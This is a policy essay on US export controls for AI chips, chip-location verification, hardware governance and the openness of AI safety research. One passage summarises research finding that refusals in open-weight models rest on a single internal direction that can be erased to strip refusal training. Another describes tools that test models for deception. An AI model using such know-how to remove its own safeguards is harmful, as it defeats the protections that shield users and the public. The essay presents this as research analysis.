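For years, American export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS repeated its position in 2014. The position was reasonable when export law was mainly about equipment and code, but for training a model, access to the chips is nearly as useful as owning them.

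The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chips, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates the chips because BIS already has authority over them. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

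The licence requirement also applies if the data centre later changes how it uses the chips. An operator that buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese developer may need a licence at that point. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them. Operators already providing this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk export restrictions.

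Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H200s would take about two years to do the 2×10²⁵ operations that Belfield estimates for training GPT-4. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a frontier training run at one site, but it still allows smaller projects and the running of finished models. A developer might also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for a single training run, which needs fast links between chips, but would work well for running finished models for customers.

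Controlling who rents advanced chips depends largely on whether operators know who their customers are. An operator can ask for company records, identify the ultimate parent and check where payments come from, but a Chinese developer could still rent through a reseller or a new company with hidden owners. The rule depends on what the seller or operator "knows", which may tempt some not to look closely. American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

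The same rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would divert chips elsewhere. Officials can now examine a large order before it ships, which should work better than relying on a data centre to check its customers afterwards. The rule also revives part of the Diffusion Rule's approach, for five countries instead of the whole world.

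The rule seems to leave a gap within the United States. A data centre in Texas that bought its chips from an American seller has not exported anything, so a requirement based on exports may not cover a Chinese customer who rents those chips.

### Smuggling

Some buyers break the law. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping documents to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the funding to China. They also charged other people in a related scheme, in which workers in an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

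At about $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy some 5,300 chips. That is seven times the November rule's threshold, but well short of a frontier training cluster. Prosecuted cases probably show only a small part of the trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful shipments. If the median is about right, smugglers supplied enough chips for several large clusters, although the chips may have gone to many buyers.

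Smuggling shows that some buyers evade the controls, but also that the controls have some effect. Buyers would have little reason to pay intermediaries and risk losing their money if Chinese chips were as good and as easy to get.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The most direct evidence concerns Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, reported from unnamed sources that Moonshot relies on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The article also reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely.

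The forecast comes from people whose motives are unknown, and a company that wants looser rules has reason to exaggerate the harm. Moonshot may also keep some access through licences, rentals below the threshold or H200s bought for use in China. The actual delay could therefore be much shorter. Still, the report suggests that a leading Chinese developer could not easily replace rented Nvidia chips with domestic ones.

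The models from DeepSeek and Alibaba clearly show that the controls have not kept China far from the frontier. But Chinese companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and legally rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Their progress is good evidence that loose controls do not stop a capable rival, and weaker evidence about what strict controls would do. No one can observe the models these companies would have built with unlimited chips, either.

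### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls help China's own chip industry. Before 2022, Chinese technology companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips, which were better than the local ones and came with familiar software. Companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which then have more money for research and more customers finding faults in their products. Programmers also learn to write for Chinese chips, so customers may not return to Nvidia if the controls end. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025, partly for this reason.

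Supporters reply that China was already trying to make its own chips. Its government had set targets for the industry by 2015, and it would probably keep subsidising domestic suppliers even if Nvidia could sell freely, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. They add that Chinese production is limited by shortages of advanced chipmaking machines, which BIS has controlled since 2022, and high-bandwidth memory, which it has controlled since December 2024. Extra orders from Chinese customers won't produce many more chips while factories lack both.

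The reply is persuasive for the next few years but weaker over a decade. With enough money and time, Chinese engineers may learn to build the machines and the memory themselves, and guaranteed customers make that investment safer. For example, if Chinese chips would match American ones in 2036 without the controls and in 2032 with them, the controls would limit China's computing power until 2032 but end its dependence on American suppliers four years earlier. Someone who expects the most dangerous or valuable AI systems before 2032 should accept that trade, but someone who expects them later has reason to refuse it.

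### The defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these limits into law. The annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), now includes three bills on chips: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns checks on chips' locations.

The move to add the chip bills to the defence bill was under way by July, when China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had also passed a version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in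 the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the chip bills.

Negotiators released the combined text, which includes all three bills, late on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it goes to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers. The president would still have to sign it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass the controls within days, with bipartisan support. Passage seems likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

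The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). BIS already refuses most such sales, so the ban would change little at first. But BIS could loosen its policy for the B200 as it did for the H200, and the Act would prevent that while the ban lasted. The H200 is a generation older, so the ban as Faisal describes it would leave case-by-case reviews of H200 sales in place.

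The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. Some of the most important come from allied countries, especially the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. If allies sell China equipment that American companies may not sell, Chinese factories can still expand, and the supporters' reply about chipmaking becomes much weaker.

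## Can chips prove where they are and what they are doing?

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but a seller can lose track of the chips soon after delivery. BIS can send inspectors abroad, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the agency has a small budget and outdated technology. The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package, would require some way to check whether exported chips have reached a forbidden country. One possible method is to measure how quickly each chip responds to a message.

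### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification relies on the secret key that Nvidia's advanced chips already use for attestation. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the signature. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and records how long the reply took. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply from somewhere else.

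The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a chip there would need at least 20 ms to reply over fibre, so a chip that replies in 10 ms can't be in China.

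People can slow a chip's reply, but they can't remove the delay caused by distance. A busy network or a deliberate detour could make a chip in Singapore take 40 ms to reply, the same time as a chip 4,000 km away. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. A rule based on this test has to ask owners to prove where their chips are. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, took this approach when it recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China.

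Real connections also add delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) puts the delay added at the edges of the internet at about 5 ms. An extra 5 ms on a round trip adds 500 km to the estimated distance. Singapore is far enough from China for this not to matter, but Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a 5 ms round trip between the chip and a server there would not rule out the chip being in China. A landmark server in the same building as the chip would avoid most of the problem. Using several servers also helps. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining their measurements. Each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

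GPS would be far more precise, but its signals often can't get through data centre walls, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes it as too easy to fake. Export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, so they usually don't need that precision.

### How a smuggler could cheat

A smuggler can't hide a chip in China by leaving a computer in Singapore to forward the server's messages to it, because the added delay reveals that the chip is farther away. But a smuggler who extracts the chip's key can leave a cheap computer in Singapore to sign the replies, and use the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue.

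Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 5,000 chips would have to extract 5,000 keys, unless one software flaw exposed them all. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by its hardware characteristics, which should be harder than a key to copy onto another machine. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

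Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker could take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements, or use private high-speed lines to make a chip look closer than it is. Private lines would defeat a test calibrated to ordinary internet speeds, but they are less of a threat to a test based on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10 ms round trip still puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that range does not reach Hainan.

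The more basic weakness is that location verification works only when a chip is switched on and connected. Smugglers typically divert chips in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and a chip in a crate cannot respond to a location check. BIS would learn of the diversion only when the chip failed to check in from its intended data centre.

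A developer that kept its weights on an air-gapped network, as the draft SL5 standard requires, would also have chips that could not answer an outside server, but for a legitimate reason. It might have to install a landmark server inside the secure area and carry the signed records out on a disk.

### Pings against inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed whether the available methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurement, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. Avellar and Grunewald rated many of the same methods for effectiveness and disagreed with CSET about one of them.

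| Method | What happens | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pings | Landmark servers time each chip's signed reply | High | Yes |
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check serial numbers | High | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in randomly chosen chips at short notice | High | No |
| Video inspection | Inspectors watch through cameras or direct staff carrying one | Medium | No |
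| Inventory software | The owner's systems list the chips it holds | Not rated | No |
| GPS | Satellites locate the chip | Not rated | No |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest mail-in inspections, which would give owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver a chip to an American embassy or similar office. They argue this would barely disrupt a data centre. In a study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips, operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. CSET thinks mail-in inspections are not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald mention that an owner could send a replica, or move the serial number onto a different chip. Embassy staff could address much of this objection by plugging in the chip and testing its key, but few embassies are equipped to do that.

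Inspectors on site can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had staged non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of servers already smuggled to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Pings complement inspections because a non-working replica cannot sign a challenge. An inspector who switched on a sample of machines and tested their keys would expose the replicas.

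Checking a chip's location with pings is cheap. Research from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works, puts the firmware at under $1 million. Between 100 and 500 landmark servers, at $25,000 each per year, would add $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The upper figure would buy about 420 H100s at $30,000 apiece. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is compatible with these estimates because they exclude the investigators who must follow up when a chip fails to respond.

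CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Because this held across so many scenarios, the ranking is fairly robust to the choice of numbers. The simulations can't measure how much smuggling pings would deter, which Feldgoise calls unknowable.

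CSET cautiously favours location verification, which it expects to help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns of "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention.

A single missed check is weak evidence that a chip was smuggled. Suppose exporters have a million chips abroad, smugglers have diverted 1% of them, and none of the diverted chips respond to checks. If 2% of the other chips also miss a check because of repairs or network faults, BIS will have nearly 30,000 unresponsive chips, of which about 10,000 were smuggled. But smugglers tend to divert chips in batches, so 1,000 chips from one customer that all stopped responding in the same week would justify a visit.

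CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Otherwise Nvidia would be checking on customers it has an interest in keeping.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Act's sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026. The terms here are from the March version, which negotiators could still change for the defence bill.

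The Act requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" but lets the Commerce Department choose which kinds qualify. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the options include facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. Here an attestation is a company's own statement about its chips, not the signed hardware report discussed earlier. The benefit of the Act depends heavily on the department's choice, since it could require pings for every chip or accept paperwork and occasional visits.

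The Chip Security Act is also loosely worded on inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that the Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips or hide them beforehand. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

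The March version of the bill gives Commerce a year to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027, though IAPS estimated that a systematic rollout of pings might take only six months. Within the same year, Commerce would also have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS of any signs of tampering, and of any case where a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. This wording suits pings because a chip's failure to respond would have to be reported but would not be treated as proof of diversion.

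Stronger mechanisms would come later, if at all. Commerce would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until the end of 2030. The 2025 version would have obliged the department to require any that it found appropriate, but the March version changed "shall" to "may".

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

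A cosponsor's memory of a private meeting is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with public information. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version based on delays, reportedly to appear first on its Blackwell chips. It is therefore hard to call the technology infeasible, though nobody has yet tested it across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

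### What chips can already show about their work

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues. For example, a Chinese developer can rent, legally or illegally, a chip that never leaves Malaysia. To detect this, an inspector would need to know something about the computation.

Nvidia's current chips offer attestation, which confidential computing relies on. In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate what country the chips are in. Both mainly serve the chips' owners. An attestation can show that a machine started with approved software, but not whether it is training a small medical model or a frontier model, because the same software can train either.

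Scher and Thiergart describe a way to close the gap, called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of the jobs each chip has run, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the remaining chip time was not enough for a forbidden training run. For example, a centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% of top speed, so the centre must account for at least 14.6 million, roughly two-thirds of the total.

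Verifying what chips are doing is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted with the code and data. They could also monitor a chip's electricity use from outside, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state disguising its training as other work. Several data centres might also train one model together while each stayed below the limit.

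Limits on the connections between chips avoid some of this. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. They can run a finished model, because its text answers take up little data, but they cannot contribute efficiently to a large training run, because they would have to send updates as big as the model itself. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would need access to the building to check that nobody had added a cable.

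### Chips that enforce the rules

More ambitious designs would have the hardware block forbidden work. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) collect several of these designs into a "pause button" for AI training, but concede that those needing new hardware are not ready to deploy.

With offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. An authority signs a message that names the chip and allows it, for example, 90 days of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down, and stops or slows at zero until someone loads a new licence. The method could suit an isolated cluster because it does not need a constant internet connection. A smuggled chip becomes useless once its licence expires, unless someone breaks the lock, whereas under a ping system it keeps working and the authorities have to find it. Foster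 plans to introduce a related bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, checked before a chip could connect.

In model locking, the developer encrypts the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt and run them. A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it on other hardware. This would join the two halves of the security proposal, because controlling chips would also protect weights. Confidential computing already provides parts of model locking. But if a thief extracts the decryption key from any approved chip, they can decrypt the file anywhere, and no one can lock that copy again.

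Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are the most general design. Engineers would add a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the job the owner declared, or decide which other chips the AI chip may connect to. Because the rules are software, governments could agree on new ones later without replacing the hardware. An inspector could check that the chip had followed a rule without seeing the model or the data.

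In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. They also said that the vast majority of the methods in their study needed years of research first. No large chipmaker appears to sell chips with such a processor today. A government that wants results in 2027 can use pings, inspections and attestation, and should fund research on the rest.

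### Would anyone trust these chips?

Nvidia opposes "kill switches" and backdoors in chips, and argues that foreign customers would stop trusting hardware that contained them. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, says the Act explicitly forbids them. This overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that the Act may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A later law could still require one, and Foster's planned bill sounds close to doing so. The supporters have a strong case for pings alone, since a chip can sign a random number without having to accept any shutdown command.

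Licensing also adds much more security risk than pings do. Pings use a key that is already in the chip, so they add little for an attacker to exploit beyond the new firmware and the servers. With licensing, anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and anyone who blocked new licences could eventually stop the chips used by hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. Longer licences give the authority more time to recover from an attack, but they also let smugglers use chips for longer. With a 90-day licence, a stolen cluster could run for three months, which is long enough for many training runs.

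Lost sales are a more plausible cost. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of Nvidia's chips while Congress was considering the Act in 2025. Buyers in Riyadh or Jakarta may also wonder whether American firmware updates contain anything undisclosed, and Huawei's salespeople will encourage that suspicion. The stated purposes of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) include a benefit for buyers, since verified chips could qualify for looser export controls and larger, faster shipments. That benefit has become more attractive since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries. Huawei's chips are also still well behind in quality and supply, so most customers outside China have no equal alternative yet.

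China is harder to reassure, because no one can easily prove that a chip has no hidden functions. Outside experts could examine the firmware, and the landmark operator could publish exactly what it records. But Beijing will not see an operator certified by the American government as neutral. If Chinese buyers turn down H200s as a result, the administration's policy of approving the sales would fail, though people who want tight controls may be pleased.

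Governments could also abuse these systems. A ping that places a chip within 1,000 km is too imprecise to reveal much about its owner, but a central register of owners would reveal much more. Licensing would give the issuing government real power. In a trade dispute, Washington could let an ally's licences lapse, or a president could withhold them from a company that had fallen out of favour. Requiring signatures from several countries would make this harder, but it might let any one of them block the rest. Anyone who distrusts the likely licensing authority has good reason to go no further than location checks.

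The chips already in use will limit all these measures for some years. Advanced Nvidia chips already contain the keys needed for pings, so a firmware update could add location checks to many of them. An honest owner might install it in return for easier licences, but a smuggler has no reason to. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and most of those will probably never respond to a landmark server. Older chips lose value as newer ones appear, so this gap in coverage should shrink, but until the requirement takes effect, more chips that nobody has to track will enter use every month.

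## Which safety research and tools can stay open?

Licences, guarded buildings and location checks apply to things a government can count or lock up. The proposal would let safety papers, tests and software circulate freely, so somebody has to decide which ones qualify. American officials and scientists argued over a similar question about university research during the Cold War, and the rules they settled on still affect what AI researchers may publish.

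### High fences around narrow areas

In the early 1980s, some American officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because they feared that the Soviet Union was building weapons with American research. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), agreed that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of it. Espionage, illegal trade and legal purchases of equipment accounted for more. The panel was shown no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss.

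The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four criteria. It had to be developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or have both civilian and military uses and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, apart from friendly countries with equally secure controls.

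Few fields met all four criteria. The National Academies explained that research on monoclonal antibodies moved quickly but offered no obvious military advantage, while aerodynamics had many military uses but changed slowly. Parts of microelectronics came closest. For research that met the criteria but did not need to be secret, the government could keep citizens of certain countries off the project and take 60 days to request changes to a manuscript, but it could not order those changes.

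A later policy statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, called this kind of approach building "high fences around narrow areas". The panel itself called it "security by accomplishment", arguing that the United States would stay ahead by inventing things faster than its rivals could copy them, and that open criticism helped by catching mistakes early. The case for openness is stronger for AI safety in one respect, because an American company loses something if a rival copies its faster chip but may benefit if the rival copies its method for catching a deceptive model.

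Another of the panel's reassurances holds less well today. The panel worried most about "recipes", the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product, but thought that people rarely passed them on in writing or in a short conversation, so a foreign visitor would have to work in the laboratory for a long time to learn one. In AI, the recipe is often code that anyone can copy.

In 1985, President Reagan's administration adopted a simpler rule that dropped the Corson panel's middle category. *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, provided that the products of federally funded "fundamental research" would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. An agency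 that needed to control the results had to classify them, ideally making that decision before it awarded the grant.

The rule had gaps. Physics Today pointed out that agencies could still review research in progress and classify it later, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also criticised this loophole. The directive also made an exception for restrictions in existing statutes. It still lasted, and Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it in 2001, according to the National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007).

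For AI, the larger gap is that NSDD-189 covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. It gives some protection to a university group studying deception in models on a government grant, and none to a company-funded safety team at OpenAI or Anthropic. The directive suited a period when the government paid for much of the sensitive research, but a lot of safety research now happens inside the companies that build the models.

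### What export law leaves alone

Export law contains a broader exemption, which LSUHSC, a health sciences university in Louisiana, traces to NSDD-189. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts the technology and software that come out of such research from the export regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Researchers can post a paper online or discuss it with a colleague in Beijing without a licence. The exemption covers what the research produces, not the controlled material it uses. A university that borrowed controlled software for an experiment could publish its findings but would still have to guard the software.

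Researchers can also lose the exemption through the contracts they sign. The export-control office at LBNL, a US government laboratory in Berkeley, warns that the exemption does not cover projects that need a sponsor's approval to publish or that limit team members by citizenship. An AI company that lends a model to academics may want both conditions. The regulations do allow a short review to protect patents or remove the sponsor's confidential information, so a carefully written contract can give the company some protection while the academics keep their exemption.

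Export law also does not restrict most published information, no matter who paid for it. There are exceptions for some files that a machine can run. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations keeps some encryption software under control even after publication, unless its source code meets further conditions. The 2024 edition also controls files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun frame. Papers explaining these subjects remain unrestricted.

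Model weights are also functional files, so a government would have a precedent for controlling published weights without restricting papers. But safety software is functional too. If Congress wrote an exception for "AI software" without defining it narrowly, the exception could cover the tests and monitoring tools that the proposal is supposed to leave open.

The short-lived US control on model weights exempted open-weight models because, according to Caixin Global (2025), officials judged that the models' economic and social benefits were greater than the threat.

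China's draft export controls of October 2026 contain a similar exemption. They cover 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not apply to technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. China's commerce ministry also promised to simplify licensing for open-source exports.

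*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, applies the draft's rules to particular models. The draft would restrict a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's ten best. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the top ten, but the exemption should apply because DeepSeek has published all its weights. The exemption should not apply to ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters and is closed.

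The wording exempts technology that has *already* become public, so it is unclear whether new releases are exempt. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. If developers have to register first, the Chinese government will get some warning of each release and perhaps a chance to object.

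The draft's security rules could also restrict defensive work. According to 荣, the draft would limit exports of AI techniques for finding software vulnerabilities. Attackers want these techniques, but so do people trying to fix the software first. A published paper on them would be exempt, but a Chinese team might need a licence to give an unpublished tool to a foreign hospital.

### What developers already share

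Governments and companies already give away a good deal of safety software. Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024, is a framework for testing models. Researchers supply tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring method, and Inspect runs the test on the model they choose. It can also confine the model to an isolated environment while the model writes and runs code. Because different groups can run the same test in the same way, they can check one another's results.

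Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates a different kind of test. One AI model plays the part of a user, invents a situation and talks to the model under study, sometimes for many turns. Another model then reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. The first version came with 111 scenarios, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. The second version, released in January 2026, added more scenarios, along with measures to make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic has also released Bloom, which generates many tests of a single behaviour that the researcher describes.

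Other tools examine a model's internal workings. In May 2025 Anthropic released software for circuit tracing, which diagrams the steps between a question and an answer. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may first activate a representation of Texas and then use it to reach Austin. The public tool works on open-weight models, such as small versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama.

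In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates the activity inside a model into parts that people can often recognise, such as a response to a particular language or topic. Training hundreds of them is expensive, so universities gain a lot from getting them free. Gemma Scope 2 extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models in December 2025.

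In October 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A website operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the classifier reads a post, decides whether it breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. The operator can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

These releases show that a company can guard its best model and still share useful tools. They are weaker evidence that companies will share everything needed for safety, because companies chose what to release and had reasons to pick things they would lose little by sharing. For example, Anthropic's circuit-tracing software is public, but outsiders cannot use it on Claude without access to Claude's internals.

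### Safety research that also helps with something else

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), perhaps the most important safety method of the past decade, also made AI much more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described the approach in 2017 as a way to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly.

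RLHF later helped turn language models into products. In a 2022 paper on its InstructGPT models, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as their example of a valuable secret. A rival that had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a finished model.

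A reviewer in 2017 probably could not have known this, because the experiments involved Atari games and a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip. The reviewer might have delayed the paper for the wrong reasons or approved it without realizing what it would become. Secrecy would also have done harm, because other developers went on to use RLHF to train their models to refuse dangerous requests.

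Interpretability research has helped attackers more directly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended on one pattern of internal activity. Erasing the pattern made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The finding shows that refusal training is shallow, which developers need to know, but it also lets anyone who holds the weights undo that training with little compute.

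Publishing the paper probably did little harm, because people could already remove refusals with a little extra training. An attacker also needs the model's weights, which is a good reason to guard them more closely than the paper.

Interpretability can also make models more capable, although so far it has done less for capability than RLHF. Understanding how a model does something is often the first step towards building one that does it more efficiently. For example, when Fu, Dao and colleagues designed the new language-model architecture in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), one of their test tasks came from Anthropic's earlier work on how models copy patterns in text.

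Tests for dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, because the tests themselves may contain dangerous information. From a question about how to fix a failed experiment with a virus, a reader can learn that the failure is common, and from the answer, how to fix it. Someone altering an open-weight model to make it better at virology can also use a set of good questions to measure progress.

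Researchers have released tests of dangerous knowledge in at least two ways. The WMDP benchmark (2024), by Li, Pan and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions cover knowledge that comes before the most dangerous steps, and the researchers removed sensitive items before publishing the rest. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical laboratory problems, which are closer to what an attacker would need. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published its method and results but kept the full set of 322 questions private. Public questions are easier to check, but developers may accidentally train models on them, which would make the scores largely meaningless.

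### Do safety scores measure safety?

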